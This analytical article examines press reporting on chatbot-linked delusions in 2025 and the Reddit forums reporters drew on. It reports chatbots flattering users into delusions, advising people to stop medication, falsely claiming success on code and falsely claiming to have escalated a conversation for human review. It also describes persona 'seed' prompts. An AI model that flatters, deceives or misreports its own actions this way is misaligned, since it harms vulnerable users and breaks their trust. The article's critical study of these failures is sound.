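# Press coverage of chatbot-linked delusions and its use of Reddit forums

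## What were people reporting in spring 2025, and on which forums?

In spring 2025, people began to describe partners and relatives who had come to believe, after long conversations with ChatGPT, that the chatbot was conscious, divine, or revealing hidden truths to them. ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, runs on a large language model, which composes text by predicting likely next words. From May 2025, Rolling Stone, the technology site Futurism, The New York Times and other outlets reported on such cases, which became popularly known as "AI psychosis". Some of the first accounts came from Reddit, a website made up of topic forums called subreddits. Subreddits have names in the form r/name, and volunteer moderators set their rules.

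### The r/ChatGPT thread

The best-known early account, titled "Chatgpt induced psychosis", appeared on r/ChatGPT around the end of April 2025. Rolling Stone, which interviewed the poster and others for a 4 May article, identified her as a 27-year-old teacher. She wrote that her partner was convinced ChatGPT "gives him the answers to the universe." She had read his chat logs and found replies that treated him as the next messiah. YourTango's *People Are Developing Delusions & 'Psychosis' From Using ChatGPT* (2025) quoted more of the post. Her partner thought he would probably leave her if she did not use ChatGPT too; they had been together for seven years and owned a home. The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald paraphrased her as saying that, as far as she could see, the program was doing nothing special except addressing him as a superior being.

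According to Rolling Stone, people replied with similar stories about loved ones who had fallen into spiritual mania or prophecy. Some believed they had a sacred mission, others that they had brought a real mind to life in the software. VICE's *ChatGPT Is Giving People Extreme Spiritual Delusions* also described accounts in the thread of people who saw ChatGPT as a gateway to God, or as God.

Most of these accounts came from a spouse or relative rather than the person with the beliefs, and the writers were anonymous. The thread is good evidence that a number of people had noticed the same thing at home, independently or nearly so. But people with a matching story had more reason than others to reply to a title like "Chatgpt induced psychosis", so the thread doesn't show how common the experience was. The teacher's account is somewhat stronger than the rest because she had looked at the logs.

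### Delusion, psychosis and the label

The teacher chose the word "psychosis". In psychiatry, it refers to a state in which a person has difficulty telling what is real from what is not. Clinicians recognise it by a group of symptoms defined in two manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two manuals with each other and with the chatbot cases reported so far.

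Delusions are the most important symptom here. The DSM-5-TR defines them as fixed beliefs that do not change in the light of conflicting evidence. The ICD-11 defines them similarly but excludes beliefs that are normal in the person's culture, such as ordinary religious faith. Hallucinations are perceptions without an outside stimulus, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. Other symptoms include disorganised speech and behaviour, a loss of motivation or emotional expression, and the feeling that an outside force controls one's thoughts.

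In the chatbot cases, Au Yeung and colleagues found delusions far more often than anything else on this list. Reports of hallucinations were rare, and the jumbled speech typical of some psychotic illness was not prominent. People withdrew from friends and family but turned intensely towards the chatbot, whereas a patient with schizophrenia might lose interest in company altogether.

"AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis, because neither the DSM nor the ICD-11 includes it and clinicians have not agreed on criteria for it. The phrase also implies that the AI caused the illness, which nobody has established. Psychiatrists can already use an existing category, such as the ICD-11's "acute and transient psychotic disorder", and record chatbot use as something that may have helped bring on the episode. They disagree about whether the label "AI psychosis" is useful. "AI-associated delusions" is a more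 careful term for false, fixed beliefs that form or worsen during heavy chatbot use, because it does not imply that the AI caused them.

### A warning from 2023

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, had raised the possibility of chatbot-linked delusions well before the press did. His editorial appeared in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. He had tried the chatbots himself and had a "gut feeling" that they could be risky for people prone to delusions, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*.

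According to Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, Østergaard argued that using a chatbot feels like a conversation with somebody, even though the user knows that nobody is there. He thought that this "cognitive dissonance" could set off psychosis in predisposed people, especially if the chatbot went along with far-fetched ideas. He had no verified cases, so he made up examples. In one, a user believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot. In another, a user believes that a plan they devised with ChatGPT will save the planet's climate. *Chatbots and delusions*, a later scholarly article, describes the concern as pure speculation at the time.

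Few people read the editorial until the press stories appeared. Dolan reported that its monthly views rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025. By then Østergaard had received many messages from chatbot users and especially from their relatives. He told Aarhus University that he was personally "quite certain" of a causal link, but added that his opinion was uninteresting until somebody tested it. The editorial has some value as evidence because he reached the idea without any headlines to suggest it. The messages are weaker evidence because, much like the replies on r/ChatGPT, they came from people who were looking for someone to hear their story.

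### How a chatbot comes to agree with its user

Østergaard worried about chatbots going along with strange ideas. Their tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy, and it is largely a by-product of training.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to a prompt, and OpenAI scores the responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The scores combine several "reward signals", including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

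Research reviewed by Au Yeung and colleagues found that human raters prefer answers that match their own beliefs, accurate or not. Raters therefore score agreement higher than it deserves, and training reinforces whatever scores well. Trained models show this effect. On SycEval, a test built from mathematics and medical questions, models gave up a correct answer to match a user's wrong one in 14.66% of cases.

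A long conversation can compound this because the model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If a user floats an odd idea and the model praises it, the user may put the idea more strongly in the next message. The model then responds to a text that contains both the idea and the praise. On another test, SYCON-Bench, models under sustained pressure from a user typically abandoned their first position within a few turns.

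Those tests measure only the model's side of the exchange. Au Yeung and colleagues propose that the user also shapes the replies, which in turn shape what the user believes. They call the result an "echo chamber of one"; a long exchange of this kind is also called a "delusional spiral". This is still a proposal, and Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, call their own version of the mechanism provisional too. In their version, a user's existing vulnerability interacts with the chatbot's sycophancy and factual errors.

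### Two changes to ChatGPT in April 2025

OpenAI altered ChatGPT twice in the weeks before the thread appeared, and both changes bear on this mechanism.

The first change concerned memory. Until then, ChatGPT had carried over between conversations only particular facts it had saved about a user. From 10 April it could draw on all of a user's past conversations, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a page the company has since updated. Plus and Pro subscribers got the change first, and free users got a lighter version in June. For many paying users, a theme or a flattering title from an old conversation could now turn up in a new one.

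The second change was an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then ran on. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, which made the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer account on 2 May, it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The company's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some of its expert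 testers had said that the model felt "slightly off", but trial users liked it, and OpenAI released it.

OpenAI said the model had not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users had noticed this too. YourTango described a Reddit post, widely shared at the time, in which a user tested ChatGPT to make a point. The user told it they had decided to stop psychiatric medication for the sake of a "spiritual journey", and ChatGPT warmly congratulated them.

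The dates do not fit the idea that the faulty update produced the stories on r/ChatGPT. The teacher told Rolling Stone that her partner's beliefs had taken hold over four or five weeks, starting from ordinary use of ChatGPT to organise his day. Counting back from the thread, that process began in late March or the first days of April, before the update and probably before the memory change as well. The update was in general use for only about four days. It could have made his state worse, and the teacher seems to have thought it did, because she said his more extreme remarks became milder once she had persuaded him of the problem and he was using an earlier model. But this is one person's account of one man, and other changes in the same days, including her arguments, may have played a part. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

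### Three forums with different purposes

Reddit's forums differ in purpose and in who writes there, so it matters which one an account came from. People confused the sources early on. For example, "ChatGPT induced psychosis" was the title of a single thread on r/ChatGPT, but it was described as "a forum on Reddit" in a TikTok video that YourTango included in its article.

r/ChatGPT is for people who use the product, whatever they use it for. highplainsdem (2025), in *People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies*, a post on the political forum Democratic Underground, listed other r/ChatGPT threads from around the same days. One user credited ChatGPT with helping more than 15 years of therapy had. Another wanted to stop using it as a therapist, and a third asked whether it ever called anything a bad idea. The teacher's post thus reached a broad audience, many of whom already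 talked to the program about their private lives and some of whom had begun to wonder about its agreeableness.

r/ArtificialSentience has a narrower subject. It is a forum for claims and arguments about whether AI systems are conscious. Someone who believes that their own chatbot has woken up can make the case there in the first person, and others can dispute it. The teacher's thread had no connection with it.

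r/accelerate is a forum for enthusiasts of faster AI progress. Its founders wanted an alternative to r/singularity and r/futurology, which they considered too sceptical, according to the Latin Times. The "singularity" in these discussions is a hypothetical point at which AI begins to advance beyond human understanding or control. Enthusiasm for AI does not extend to every claim about it: 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* later reported that the moderators had been banning people who thought they had created a god or become one.

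### Belief in a conscious AI

Thinking that an AI may be conscious is not in itself a delusion, so it is unclear what should count as one on a forum like r/ArtificialSentience. Scientists have no settled theory of consciousness to check the idea against, and *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) notes that theories are multiplying rather than converging. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) says that claims of consciousness in current chatbots go beyond the evidence and expert consensus, but that it is unclear which of these claims are rational and which are delusional.

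The belief is not very rare either. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a July 2026 YouGov poll of 1,110 American adults, in which roughly 10% to 20% thought that AI systems were already conscious. Hardly anyone would call all of those people psychotic. People often believe things that go beyond the evidence, but under the diagnostic manuals a belief is a delusion only if it stays fixed despite contrary evidence.

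A chatbot's claim to have feelings doesn't usually persuade people on its own either. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* describes an experiment in which participants talked to an AI that said it was sentient. Their ratings of its sentience started very low and ended only slightly higher, and most thought the feelings it displayed were fake. The people described in the r/ChatGPT thread had usually been talking to ChatGPT for much longer, and their beliefs went further. The teacher's partner told her that he had made his AI self-aware, and then that he was God.

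Rolling Stone wrote that the people in the thread all seemed to share "a complete disconnection from reality". That may be fair for someone who believes he is God, but a reader of the thread cannot tell whether it is fair for someone whose wife reports only that he thinks his chatbot is alive. It would depend on how firmly he held the idea and how he responded to reasons to doubt it, which a short post by a worried relative rarely covers.

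## What did the main articles report, and how did they find their cases?

Reporters could ask about details that a short Reddit post leaves out, such as how a belief began, what else was happening in the person's life and whether a chat log still existed. They found people in different ways, which often determined what they could check.

### Rolling Stone

For Rolling Stone's 4 May article, Miles Klee interviewed five people about their own or a partner's experience. Only two clearly came from the r/ChatGPT thread: the teacher who had started it and a 38-year-old woman who had replied. The woman's husband, a mechanic in Idaho, had used ChatGPT to solve problems at work and later to translate Spanish. She said it then told him that his questions had brought it to life, and gave him the title "spark bearer". He came to believe it had given him plans for a teleporter. She was afraid to argue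 too hard in case he left her.

Klee also spoke to a Midwestern man in his forties, but did not say whether the man came from the thread. The man's estranged wife was "talking to God and angels via ChatGPT" and suspected him of working for the CIA. He said she had shown some grandiose ideas before.

Klee also didn't explain how he had found Kat, a 41-year-old who works for an education nonprofit. She had just learned of the thread and was relieved not to be alone. Before they separated in August 2023, her husband had spent long periods asking an AI bot philosophical questions. When they met in February 2025, he told her that AI had helped him recover a memory of a babysitter trying to drown him, and that he was statistically the luckiest man on Earth. His preoccupation started at least 20 months before OpenAI's April 2025 changes, so those changes can't have caused it.

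Sem, a 45-year-old man, was the only one of the five who described his own use. He had asked ChatGPT to act like a person while it helped him with coding, and it named itself after a figure from Greek myth. The character kept returning in chats where he had told ChatGPT to ignore earlier conversations, and even after he had deleted his chat history. Sem knew that ChatGPT was not sentient by any established definition, but given his history of mental health problems, he sometimes wondered whether he was in his right mind. A belief that someone doubts this much does not fit the diagnostic definition of a delusion. He had been puzzling over the character for about three weeks, so he began soon after ChatGPT gained its fuller memory on 10 April. The new memory might explain some of what he saw, though not the character's return after he had deleted his history.

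Klee had some material beyond the interviews. Sem shared transcripts on condition that Klee did not quote them, and the mechanic's wife sent a photo of one exchange. The teacher had read her partner's logs. For the other two cases, Klee relied on what a former or estranged spouse remembered. OpenAI did not immediately reply to a request for comment.

Two outside experts offered explanations. Nate Sharadin, a fellow at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, speculated that people already prone to psychological problems now had a constant companion "with whom to co-experience their delusions". Erin Westgate, a psychologist at the University of Florida, said that people make sense of their lives by telling stories about them, and that writing these stories down can do them good. A therapist also helps with this, she said, but steers clients away from harmful stories, whereas ChatGPT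 lacks any standard for what makes a good story. Her explanation, unlike Sharadin's, doesn't assume an existing vulnerability, so it could apply to someone with no history of illness. Both experts were discussing the general pattern and had not assessed any of the five.

### Futurism and its tip line

Futurism's first article on the subject, Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions* (May 2025), summarised Klee's article and mixed up two of the women in it. Tangermann attributed the teacher's words about her partner, including the "spiral starchild" messages, to Kat, so readers would think that one man had both the soap conspiracy theory and the cosmic titles. He also wrote that ChatGPT might be driving "countless" users into psychosis, which is far more than five interviews and a Reddit thread could show. The article included an appeal for readers to write in, anonymously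 if they wished, about their own or a relative's experience.

In June, Maggie Harrison Dupré published Futurism's first original investigation, *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions* (2025). Her sources were mostly relatives, former partners and friends, and she named none of them. One woman's former husband called ChatGPT "Mama", wore robes and posted about being a messiah. Another woman's husband had asked for help with a screenplay and within weeks believed that he and the AI had to save the planet from climate disaster. His case was much like a hypothetical one Østergaard had described in 2023. A third man had become homeless and was cutting off anyone who tried to help him.

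Some families gave Dupré screenshots of the conversations. In one, ChatGPT told a man that the FBI was targeting him and that he could read secret CIA files with his mind. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, reviewed the conversations and concluded that the chatbot was making delusions worse. Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, read some of ChatGPT's replies and thought they were the wrong way to respond to someone who was psychotic. The screenshots are good evidence of what ChatGPT told these users, but families in distress tend to save the most alarming passages.

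Dupré asked whether chatbot use was causing the crises or people in crisis were turning to chatbots, and thought the answer was probably "somewhere in between". Girgis compared a chatbot to peer pressure that makes an existing problem worse. One former partner told Dupré that ChatGPT had not been the only factor but had sped things up. OpenAI replied in a short statement that it had built in safeguards and was still improving them.

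More accounts from friends and family "kept pouring in" while Dupré was working on the story, which repeated the appeal for tips. Within the week, Al-Sibai's *ChatGPT Is Telling People With Psychiatric Problems to Go Off Their Meds* returned to one of Dupré's cases, a woman with schizophrenia who had stopped her medication. The woman had told her family that ChatGPT agreed she was not schizophrenic, and her sister relayed this to Futurism. Neither article mentions a log of that exchange, so the claim about ChatGPT's advice is third-hand. Al-Sibai added that Futurism had heard of other people who had stopped treatment for schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and asked for tips again.

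Dupré's second investigation, Futurism's *People Are Being Involuntarily Committed, Jailed After Spiraling Into "ChatGPT Psychosis"* (2025), came later in June. It begins with a man whose wife said he had no history of psychosis. About 12 weeks earlier, he had asked ChatGPT for help with a gardening and construction project. He came to believe that he had created a sentient AI. He lost his job, stopped sleeping, and was involuntarily committed to psychiatric care after an apparent suicide attempt. Another man, in his early forties, described his own ten-day breakdown. He had admitted himself to care and remembered little of what came before. Friends of a third man, who had schizophrenia, described his romance with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. In extensive logs, Copilot declared its love for him and agreed to stay up late with him after he had stopped his medication. Police arrested him in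 early June for a non-violent offence, and he went from jail to a mental health facility.

Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, read details of these cases and some of the conversations. He agreed that they looked like "delusional psychosis" and said he had seen similar patients in his own practice. His opinion is therefore more useful than that of an expert who had only read the articles, although he was still judging these people from documents. OpenAI said it had hired a full-time psychiatrist, but it had no answer when Futurism asked what families should do in such a crisis.

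Futurism had collected more cases than Rolling Stone, but didn't say how many came from people who had answered its appeals. In its first investigation, Futurism called the phenomenon "extremely widespread", but a tip line, like the r/ChatGPT thread, mostly attracts people with a matching story.

### Eugene Torres and the Reddit post about Andrew's wife

In The New York Times of 13 June 2025, the technology reporter Kashmir Hill opened *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* with her best-known case, Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan. In May, soon after a difficult break-up, Torres had started discussing with ChatGPT the idea that the world is a computer simulation. He answered "not really" to its question about whether reality had ever seemed to glitch, but said he did feel that something was wrong with the world. ChatGPT's replies grew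 longer and more excited in tone, and described him as one of the "Breakers", souls sent into false systems to wake them from within.

For about a week, Torres believed he had to escape from a false universe. He talked to ChatGPT for up to 16 hours a day. He followed its instructions to give up sleeping pills and an anti-anxiety drug, take more ketamine and cut ties with friends and family. When he asked whether he could fly from the top of a 19-storey building, ChatGPT told him he would not fall if he truly believed he could.

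Torres eventually accused the chatbot of lying. It replied that it had manipulated him and 12 other people, and it told him to expose this to OpenAI and the press, including Hill. Her colleagues had recently received quite a few messages from people whose chatbots had told them to reveal some great discovery. Cases that reach a newspaper this way will tend to involve secrets and missions, because someone whose delusion is private has no reason to write.

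ChatGPT's confession is not evidence that the 12 other people existed. Jared Moore, a computer science researcher at Stanford, thought the chatbot was "still being sycophantic" by giving Torres the confession he now wanted. Torres believed the new story too. When the article appeared, he thought he was in contact with a sentient AI and had to protect its morality.

Torres gave Hill a transcript of more than 2,000 pages from that week, and the psychologist Todd Essig read parts of it. Torres and his mother said he had no history of mental illness that might explain a break with reality. OpenAI would not give Hill an interview but sent a statement saying it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might "unintentionally reinforce or amplify existing, negative behavior". It later sent Dupré much the same text.

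Hill wrote in the first sentence that ChatGPT "distorted Eugene Torres's sense of reality". Gruber (2025), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, objected the same day that Hill had shown ChatGPT feeding delusions but had no evidence that it caused them. He was right that a transcript cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot, especially when Torres was also recovering from a break-up and taking ketamine. But "feeding" slightly understates ChatGPT's role in the transcript. ChatGPT brought up glitches in reality before Torres had reported any, and it supplied the "Breakers" and several of the dangerous instructions.

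Hill's article drew on Reddit in a different way. A farmer named Andrew told Hill that his wife, Allyson, spent hours a day talking through ChatGPT to what she took to be spirits, and that she had attacked him during an argument about it. Allyson also spoke to Hill and insisted she was not "crazy". Andrew had told a friend who worked in AI, and the friend posted about it on Reddit and received many similar stories. One came from Kent Taylor, whose son Alexander, 35, had diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. Alexander had fallen in love with an AI character called Juliet and believed that OpenAI had killed her. In April, police shot him dead when he charged at them with a knife. Transcripts of his chats supported his father's account.

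Hill wrote that stories of "ChatGPT-induced psychosis" filled Reddit, but she named no subreddit, so it is unclear whether the friend's post was on r/ChatGPT or r/ArtificialSentience. Rolling Stone and Futurism also reported Alexander Taylor's death, so adding up the cases in different outlets would count some people more than once.

### Allan Brooks's 21 days

The Times also found Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, through Reddit. Its reporters contacted him after he posted a comment there about his experience. Their reconstruction appeared in August 2025, and the Indian news site DT Next carried the text as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. The article does not name the subreddit either.

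Brooks gave the reporters all his conversations with ChatGPT, and they analysed those from 6 May onwards. In 300 hours over 21 days, he wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. The reporters read hundreds of pages themselves, used AI systems to search the rest and summarise each day, and wrote code to check the statistics.

They could use the log to follow the belief from its beginning. Brooks asked for a simple explanation of pi, then remarked that physics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, saw that reply as the point where a fairly accurate conversation turned into flattery. By midnight, eight hours after the first question, Brooks was asking whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT said he was "not even remotely crazy".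 He asked for a similar reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time.

Brooks's ideas became a theory of numbers that change over time. ChatGPT told Brooks that it had tested the theory by breaking the encryption that protects global payments, and that he should warn the authorities. He wrote to security professionals and the US National Security Agency. The mathematician Terence Tao examined the formulas and programs for the Times and was not persuaded, finding that they blurred technical terms with their everyday meanings. ChatGPT had at first written real programs, but when these made little progress it falsely reported success. Brooks had not finished high school and could not tell the real results from the false ones.

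Brooks stopped believing the theory after he described all of it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance of its being true close to zero. The reporters later gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 short sections of the original conversation, with fewer than 20 messages as context, and asked for the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, so Brooks's experience doesn't show that Gemini was a safer product. Gemini helped him because he presented the claim all at once, without a long build-up of enthusiastic messages beforehand.

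Toner compared a chatbot to an improvising actor who keeps adding to the scene. She also suspected that ChatGPT's new cross-chat memory, which the article dated to February, played a part. OpenAI's release dates make it doubtful that this feature started Brooks's delusion, because he was still on the free plan when the flattery began, and free users did not get even the lighter version of it until June. Both he and Torres ran into trouble after OpenAI had withdrawn the faulty GPT-4o update.

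Professionals disagreed about what had happened to Brooks, even with the full log. Vasan, who was not treating him, read hundreds of pages of it and saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features". She thought his cannabis use was significant, but Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without trouble. The therapist he began seeing in July, after the episode was over, did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

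Hill then put Brooks in touch with Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, who analysed the same log with Brooks's permission. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, concentrated on what the company could have done. When Brooks tried to report the problem, ChatGPT told him it had flagged the conversation for human review as a "high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot do this. Brooks then reported psychological harm to the company's support staff, who replied with advice on changing the name ChatGPT used for him. Adler also found that OpenAI already had safety tools that could pick out this kind of reply, since they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages in the log.

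Brooks also met a handful of others on Reddit, and they formed a support group called the Human Line, which had about 200 members by January 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026).

In November, Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported on events inside OpenAI in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (The New York Times, 2025). The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It had by then found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalized and three died. The article doesn't explain how the reporters found or selected these cases.

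The interviews helped clarify the timing. In late April, OpenAI restored a version of GPT-4o from late March, which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had included among the updates that made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Milder sycophancy could therefore have been present both before and after the few days of the April update, when the teacher's partner, Torres and Brooks were all using ChatGPT. That version is unlikely to explain everything, because Altman and other executives were already receiving strange emails from users in March.

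### The Wall Street Journal's public logs

The Wall Street Journal also began with a single case. In July 2025, Julie Jargon profiled Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old autistic man with no previous diagnosis of mental illness. Irwin had asked ChatGPT to find flaws in his amateur theory of faster-than-light travel. It convinced him that he had made a breakthrough, and he later needed hospital treatment for psychosis. The headline, *He Had Dangerous Delusions. ChatGPT Admitted It Made Them Worse* (2025), presents the chatbot's admission as news. The admission is weak evidence, like the confession to Torres, because a chatbot that tends to agree with people will also agree that it has done harm.

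For its next article, the paper instead used ChatGPT conversations that were publicly indexed on the internet. Sam Schechner had heard that there were a large number of them, and the data reporter Sam Kessler helped to collect them, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*. Landymore's *Leaked Logs Show ChatGPT Coaxing Users Into Psychosis* put the collection at thousands of chats and called them "leaked", although they were already public.

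Wall Street Journal reporters found dozens of recent chats in which ChatGPT made false or otherworldly claims to users who seemed to believe them. Slashdot's *WSJ Finds 'Dozens' of Delusional Claims from AI Chats* quoted several. In an exchange of hundreds of messages, ChatGPT said that it was in contact with extraterrestrials and that the user came from the planet "Lyra". In another, from late July, it predicted that the Antichrist would cause a financial collapse within two months.

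This method let the Journal find cases without relying on a worried relative, a tip line or a user who contacted the press. It also gave reporters the chatbot's actual words in many conversations. But because they started from text, they could not always know who had written it. Some users may have been writing fiction or testing the chatbot, and the reporters couldn't tell from a log whether a person had lost a job or gone to hospital. Finding dozens of cases among thousands of chats also doesn't establish how common they are, because people who make their chats public may differ from those who don't.

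Later cases reached The Wall Street Journal through tips. A resident of Greenwich, Connecticut, alerted Jargon to Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother and himself after posting long exchanges with ChatGPT online. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had encouraged him to contact outside professionals. The paper checked this against his public chats and found that the chatbot had suggested emergency services when he claimed that someone had poisoned him. The Soelberg article brought Jargon a tip about Jonathan Gavalas, who died by suicide after falling in love with a character created by Gemini.

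### Sources and forums compared

| Article | Route to cases | Material checked | Forum named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling Stone, May 2025 | r/ChatGPT thread for two people; unstated for the rest | One user's transcripts; a photo of one exchange | r/ChatGPT |
| Tangermann, May 2025 | Rolling Stone's article | Nothing new | Reddit, no subreddit |
| Futurism, early June 2025 | Friends and relatives | Some screenshots, which two psychiatrists reviewed | An AI subreddit, unnamed |
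| Futurism, late June 2025 | Friends and relatives; one man's own account | Some chats and case details, which one psychiatrist reviewed | None |
| The New York Times, June 2025 | Torres's message to Hill; a Reddit post for the Taylor case | Torres's transcript of over 2,000 pages; Taylor's transcripts | Reddit, no subreddit |
| DT Next (Times text), August 2025 | Brooks's Reddit comment | Full chat export; over 3,000 pages analysed | Reddit, no subreddit |
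| The New York Times, November 2025 | Unstated for the nearly 50 cases | Interviews with over 40 current and former OpenAI employees | None |
| The Wall Street Journal, August 2025 | Publicly indexed chats; a local tip about Soelberg | Thousands of public chats; Soelberg's posted chats | None as a route to cases |

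## When did the forums themselves become the story?

In June 2025, while other reporters were using Reddit to find people with chatbot-linked delusions, 404 Media reported on a forum that was trying to keep them out. The moderators of r/accelerate had announced that they had quietly banned "over 100" people for grandiose claims about discoveries and gods, and had seen an "uptick" in such users that month.

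### The bans on r/accelerate

One moderator put much of the blame on the chatbots. The moderator wrote that language models were "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" ("glazing" is slang for flattery) and made unstable people worse. The announcement also called the banned users "schizoposters", an internet insult derived from "schizophrenia".

The moderator gave more reasons in a passage quoted in a discussion of the article on Lemmy, a network of Reddit-like forums. Many users had linked to long, rambling instructions meant to make a chatbot act like a god. The moderators banned them without engaging "because we're not qualified and it never goes well." These users tended to be angrier about their bans than other banned users.

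The moderators judged posts, as they would with spam, and no clinician had assessed the people who wrote them. Some of those people may have been joking or writing fiction, and one person can have several accounts. The uptick is hard to interpret because press stories had been appearing since early May and may have made the moderators more alert. Still, r/accelerate's moderators were enthusiastic about AI and had little reason to invent a problem with chatbots.

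404 Media also discussed a paper on "neural howlround" by a man named Drake. Howlround is the screech a microphone makes when it picks up its own loudspeaker. Drake described a similar fault in language models that arises while they produce replies, rather than from their training data. He had reached ChatGPT's limit on conversation length, so he gave the transcript to a new conversation as a standing instruction. In one instance ChatGPT slowed down or froze, and in another it kept relating everything to the earlier conversation.

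The second result is not very surprising, because a standing instruction influences every reply. It is consistent with the idea that a chatbot's earlier words can push a conversation further in the same direction. A commenter on Lemmy, not 404 Media, dismissed Drake as just someone on the internet who had self-published an official-looking paper. Whatever Drake's credentials, the evidence is thin, because it consists of two episodes in his own work and concerns ChatGPT's output rather than anyone's beliefs.

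### What Lopez found on Reddit

Adele Lopez, a software engineer, took a broader look at such posts in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, published in September 2025 on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. She had gone through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit. Others had noticed the pattern before her. *Part Two*, a podcast episode about chatbots and cults, describes a July thread on the High Strangeness subreddit about strange posts by people whose AI had named them "torch bearer". The presenter thought this thread had inspired Lopez, but that seems to be a guess.

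Lopez described what she called "Spiral Personas", chatbot characters that talked about spirals, recursion and their own awakening. Her typical user had an ordinary Reddit account, sometimes long unused, and became interested in ChatGPT in early or mid-April 2025. The user later reported having "awakened" their AI. In May, they introduced the persona on several forums, with a few words of their own followed by a long manifesto in the persona's voice. They then largely stopped posting about their earlier interests.

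By June, many of these pairs had a project. Some shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others made "spores", which store a persona's details so a user can restore it later or move it to a different model. Users also founded subreddits, Discord servers and websites, wrote manifestos and campaigned for AI rights. By July, some accounts were posting almost nothing but AI-written text. Ordinary forums quickly removed it, which often led the users to start their own forums. Bans like those on r/accelerate may therefore have helped create the communities that journalists later wrote about.

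Lopez said she had arranged these stages partly for the sake of the narrative, and that their timing varied a lot. She called the quasi-religious ideas that the personas shared "spiralism", but was unsure whether they were a coherent belief system or just a set of recurring themes. She thought psychosis was the exception among these users. Spiralism and AI-associated delusions overlap only partly, so counting cases of one does not show how many cases there are of the other.

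It's unclear how independently the themes arose. Lopez thought most users had come to them separately, because some were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts. But in the few transcripts she found, the user had often begun with a seed prompt from somewhere else. She tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half produced the right sort of persona. People who use the same prompts will get similar results, so copying probably explains some of the resemblance.

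Some posts consisted entirely of emoji and alchemical symbols, supposedly messages from one AI to another. Lopez asked several models to translate one. Most of the translations had similar vague themes, such as freedom of thought and the need for community. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, translated it as advice on protecting human imagination, and Claude Sonnet 4 replied that it saw no meaning. Lopez concluded that the symbols did convey something, but poorly. Models trained on similar text might well associate the same symbols with the same ideas, so the test is weak evidence of a private language.

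### When it began, and how many people

Lopez found almost nothing like this before January 2025, a few cases over the next few months and a sudden rise at the start of April. She thought the most likely cause was an update to GPT-4o on 27 March. The model had been available since May 2024, so its release alone could not explain the rise, and the faulty update of late April came after the rise had begun. Later New York Times reporting on the late-March version of GPT-4o gives her explanation some support.

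Users often attributed the rise to ChatGPT's new memory, but OpenAI released it on 10 April, slightly after the rise began. Lopez still suggested in a footnote that the update was the reason spiral personas and psychosis often occurred together.

Her argument depends on dates taken from Reddit posts, and people may post weeks after an experience or misremember when it began. An error of two weeks would be enough to shift suspicion from one update to the other. Shared prompts could also have caused a sudden rise without any change to the model. She had somewhat better evidence that GPT-4o mattered in some way, because activity fell noticeably after OpenAI withdrew the model on 7 August. But OpenAI brought it back within days, which weakens the comparison.

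Lopez also listed what seemed to make people susceptible: heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. To her surprise, romantic or sexual role-play with AI did not seem to matter. She had no comparison group of other Reddit users, many of whom share these characteristics, so these are only possible risk factors.

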